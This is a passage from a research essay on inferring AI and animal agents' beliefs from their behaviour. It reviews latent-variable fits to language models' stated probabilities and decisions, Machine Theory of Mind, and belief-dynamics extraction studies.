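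The test inferred $z$ for a new case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variance. Weaker models were much less predictable. The most capable models remained predictable in a harder test, which used an area and a way of stating the stakes that the latent-variable model had not been fitted to.

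For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Their decisions also switched close to the thresholds in the instructions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. An observer could still infer how likely such a model considered one case relative to another, but a given probability would not mean the same thing in every question.

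A difference in capability may partly explain the contrast with gpt-oss-20b, which walked into walls. The question format may also contribute. Each of the 16 questions told the model to give its reasoning first, so a capable model could write down an estimate and then apply the stated rule to it. The belief would then be in the reasoning text, which fits Okcu and colleagues' finding that changing this text changes the action.

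Smolin and Wilder found further evidence for this by having two models reason about each case several times and asking for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers also predicted a decision better when they followed the same reasoning as the decision than when they followed different reasoning about the same case. An onlooker should therefore fit a belief to the individual run, not only to the model's weights.

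The study did not examine activations, so it does not show what the latent number $z$ corresponds to in them. $z$ also has no transition model, because every question starts a new conversation. Its scale comes from the models' stated probabilities, so $z$ is not a belief inferred from decisions alone.

### What an onlooker with only behaviour would miss

An observer who assumes that an agent does Bayesian updating over a full list of world states may attribute to it beliefs that its memory has partly discarded. Lambrechts and colleagues' networks, for example, discarded information about the useless variables. A free latent state fitted to actions may instead leave out information that the agent stores but doesn't act on, such as the position in the corridor, because that information doesn't help predict the actions.

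Reports can fill some of these gaps, but they are a separate output with their own errors. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) describes agents that learned to report where they thought four objects were. The reports and actions came from the same memory, but the reports did not influence the actions. A second network learned to infer the agents' beliefs by watching them, and it needed the reports as training data. From past behaviour, this network could easily tell blind agents from those that saw three squares across, but it could barely tell agents that saw seven squares across from those that saw nine.

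In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on a world model and derive bounds on what it will do in environments where it has not been observed. Even perfect inference from behaviour cannot narrow these bounds without other evidence.

Kumar, Wu and colleagues (2019) came closest to a direct test in *Belief dynamics extraction*. They fitted a model with discrete latent states to a simulated agent's behaviour in the two-food-box task that Wu and colleagues also used. The model did not assume Bayes' rule. Its transitions depended on the agent's last action, and it allowed flexible waiting times between events. Because the agent was a program, the researchers knew its beliefs about the food and could count how often each latent state coincided with each of the agent's states.

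The two sets of states formed matching clusters, so the latent states carried information about the agent's beliefs. The fitted model needed fewer states than the agent had, as expected if different beliefs sometimes lead to the same behaviour. But the paper shows the match only as a picture, without a measure of accuracy. The agent's states also included its location and rewards, which are visible in the recording, so part of the match may not reflect beliefs. The researchers also fitted the same kind of model to a macaque's behaviour at two real boxes and found states that looked like expectant waiting, but they had no access to the animal's internal beliefs for comparison.

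That model was not deep. Wu and colleagues recovered a simulated agent's beliefs more directly, but only by assuming the correct form of Bayesian update. None of these studies fits a deep state-space model to behaviour alone and checks its latent state against a belief inside the agent. The maze agents would suit this test because their memory can be read and the correct belief is known at every step. If the smallest-machine argument is right, the fitted latent state should contain which way the sign pointed but not the distance to the crossroads.
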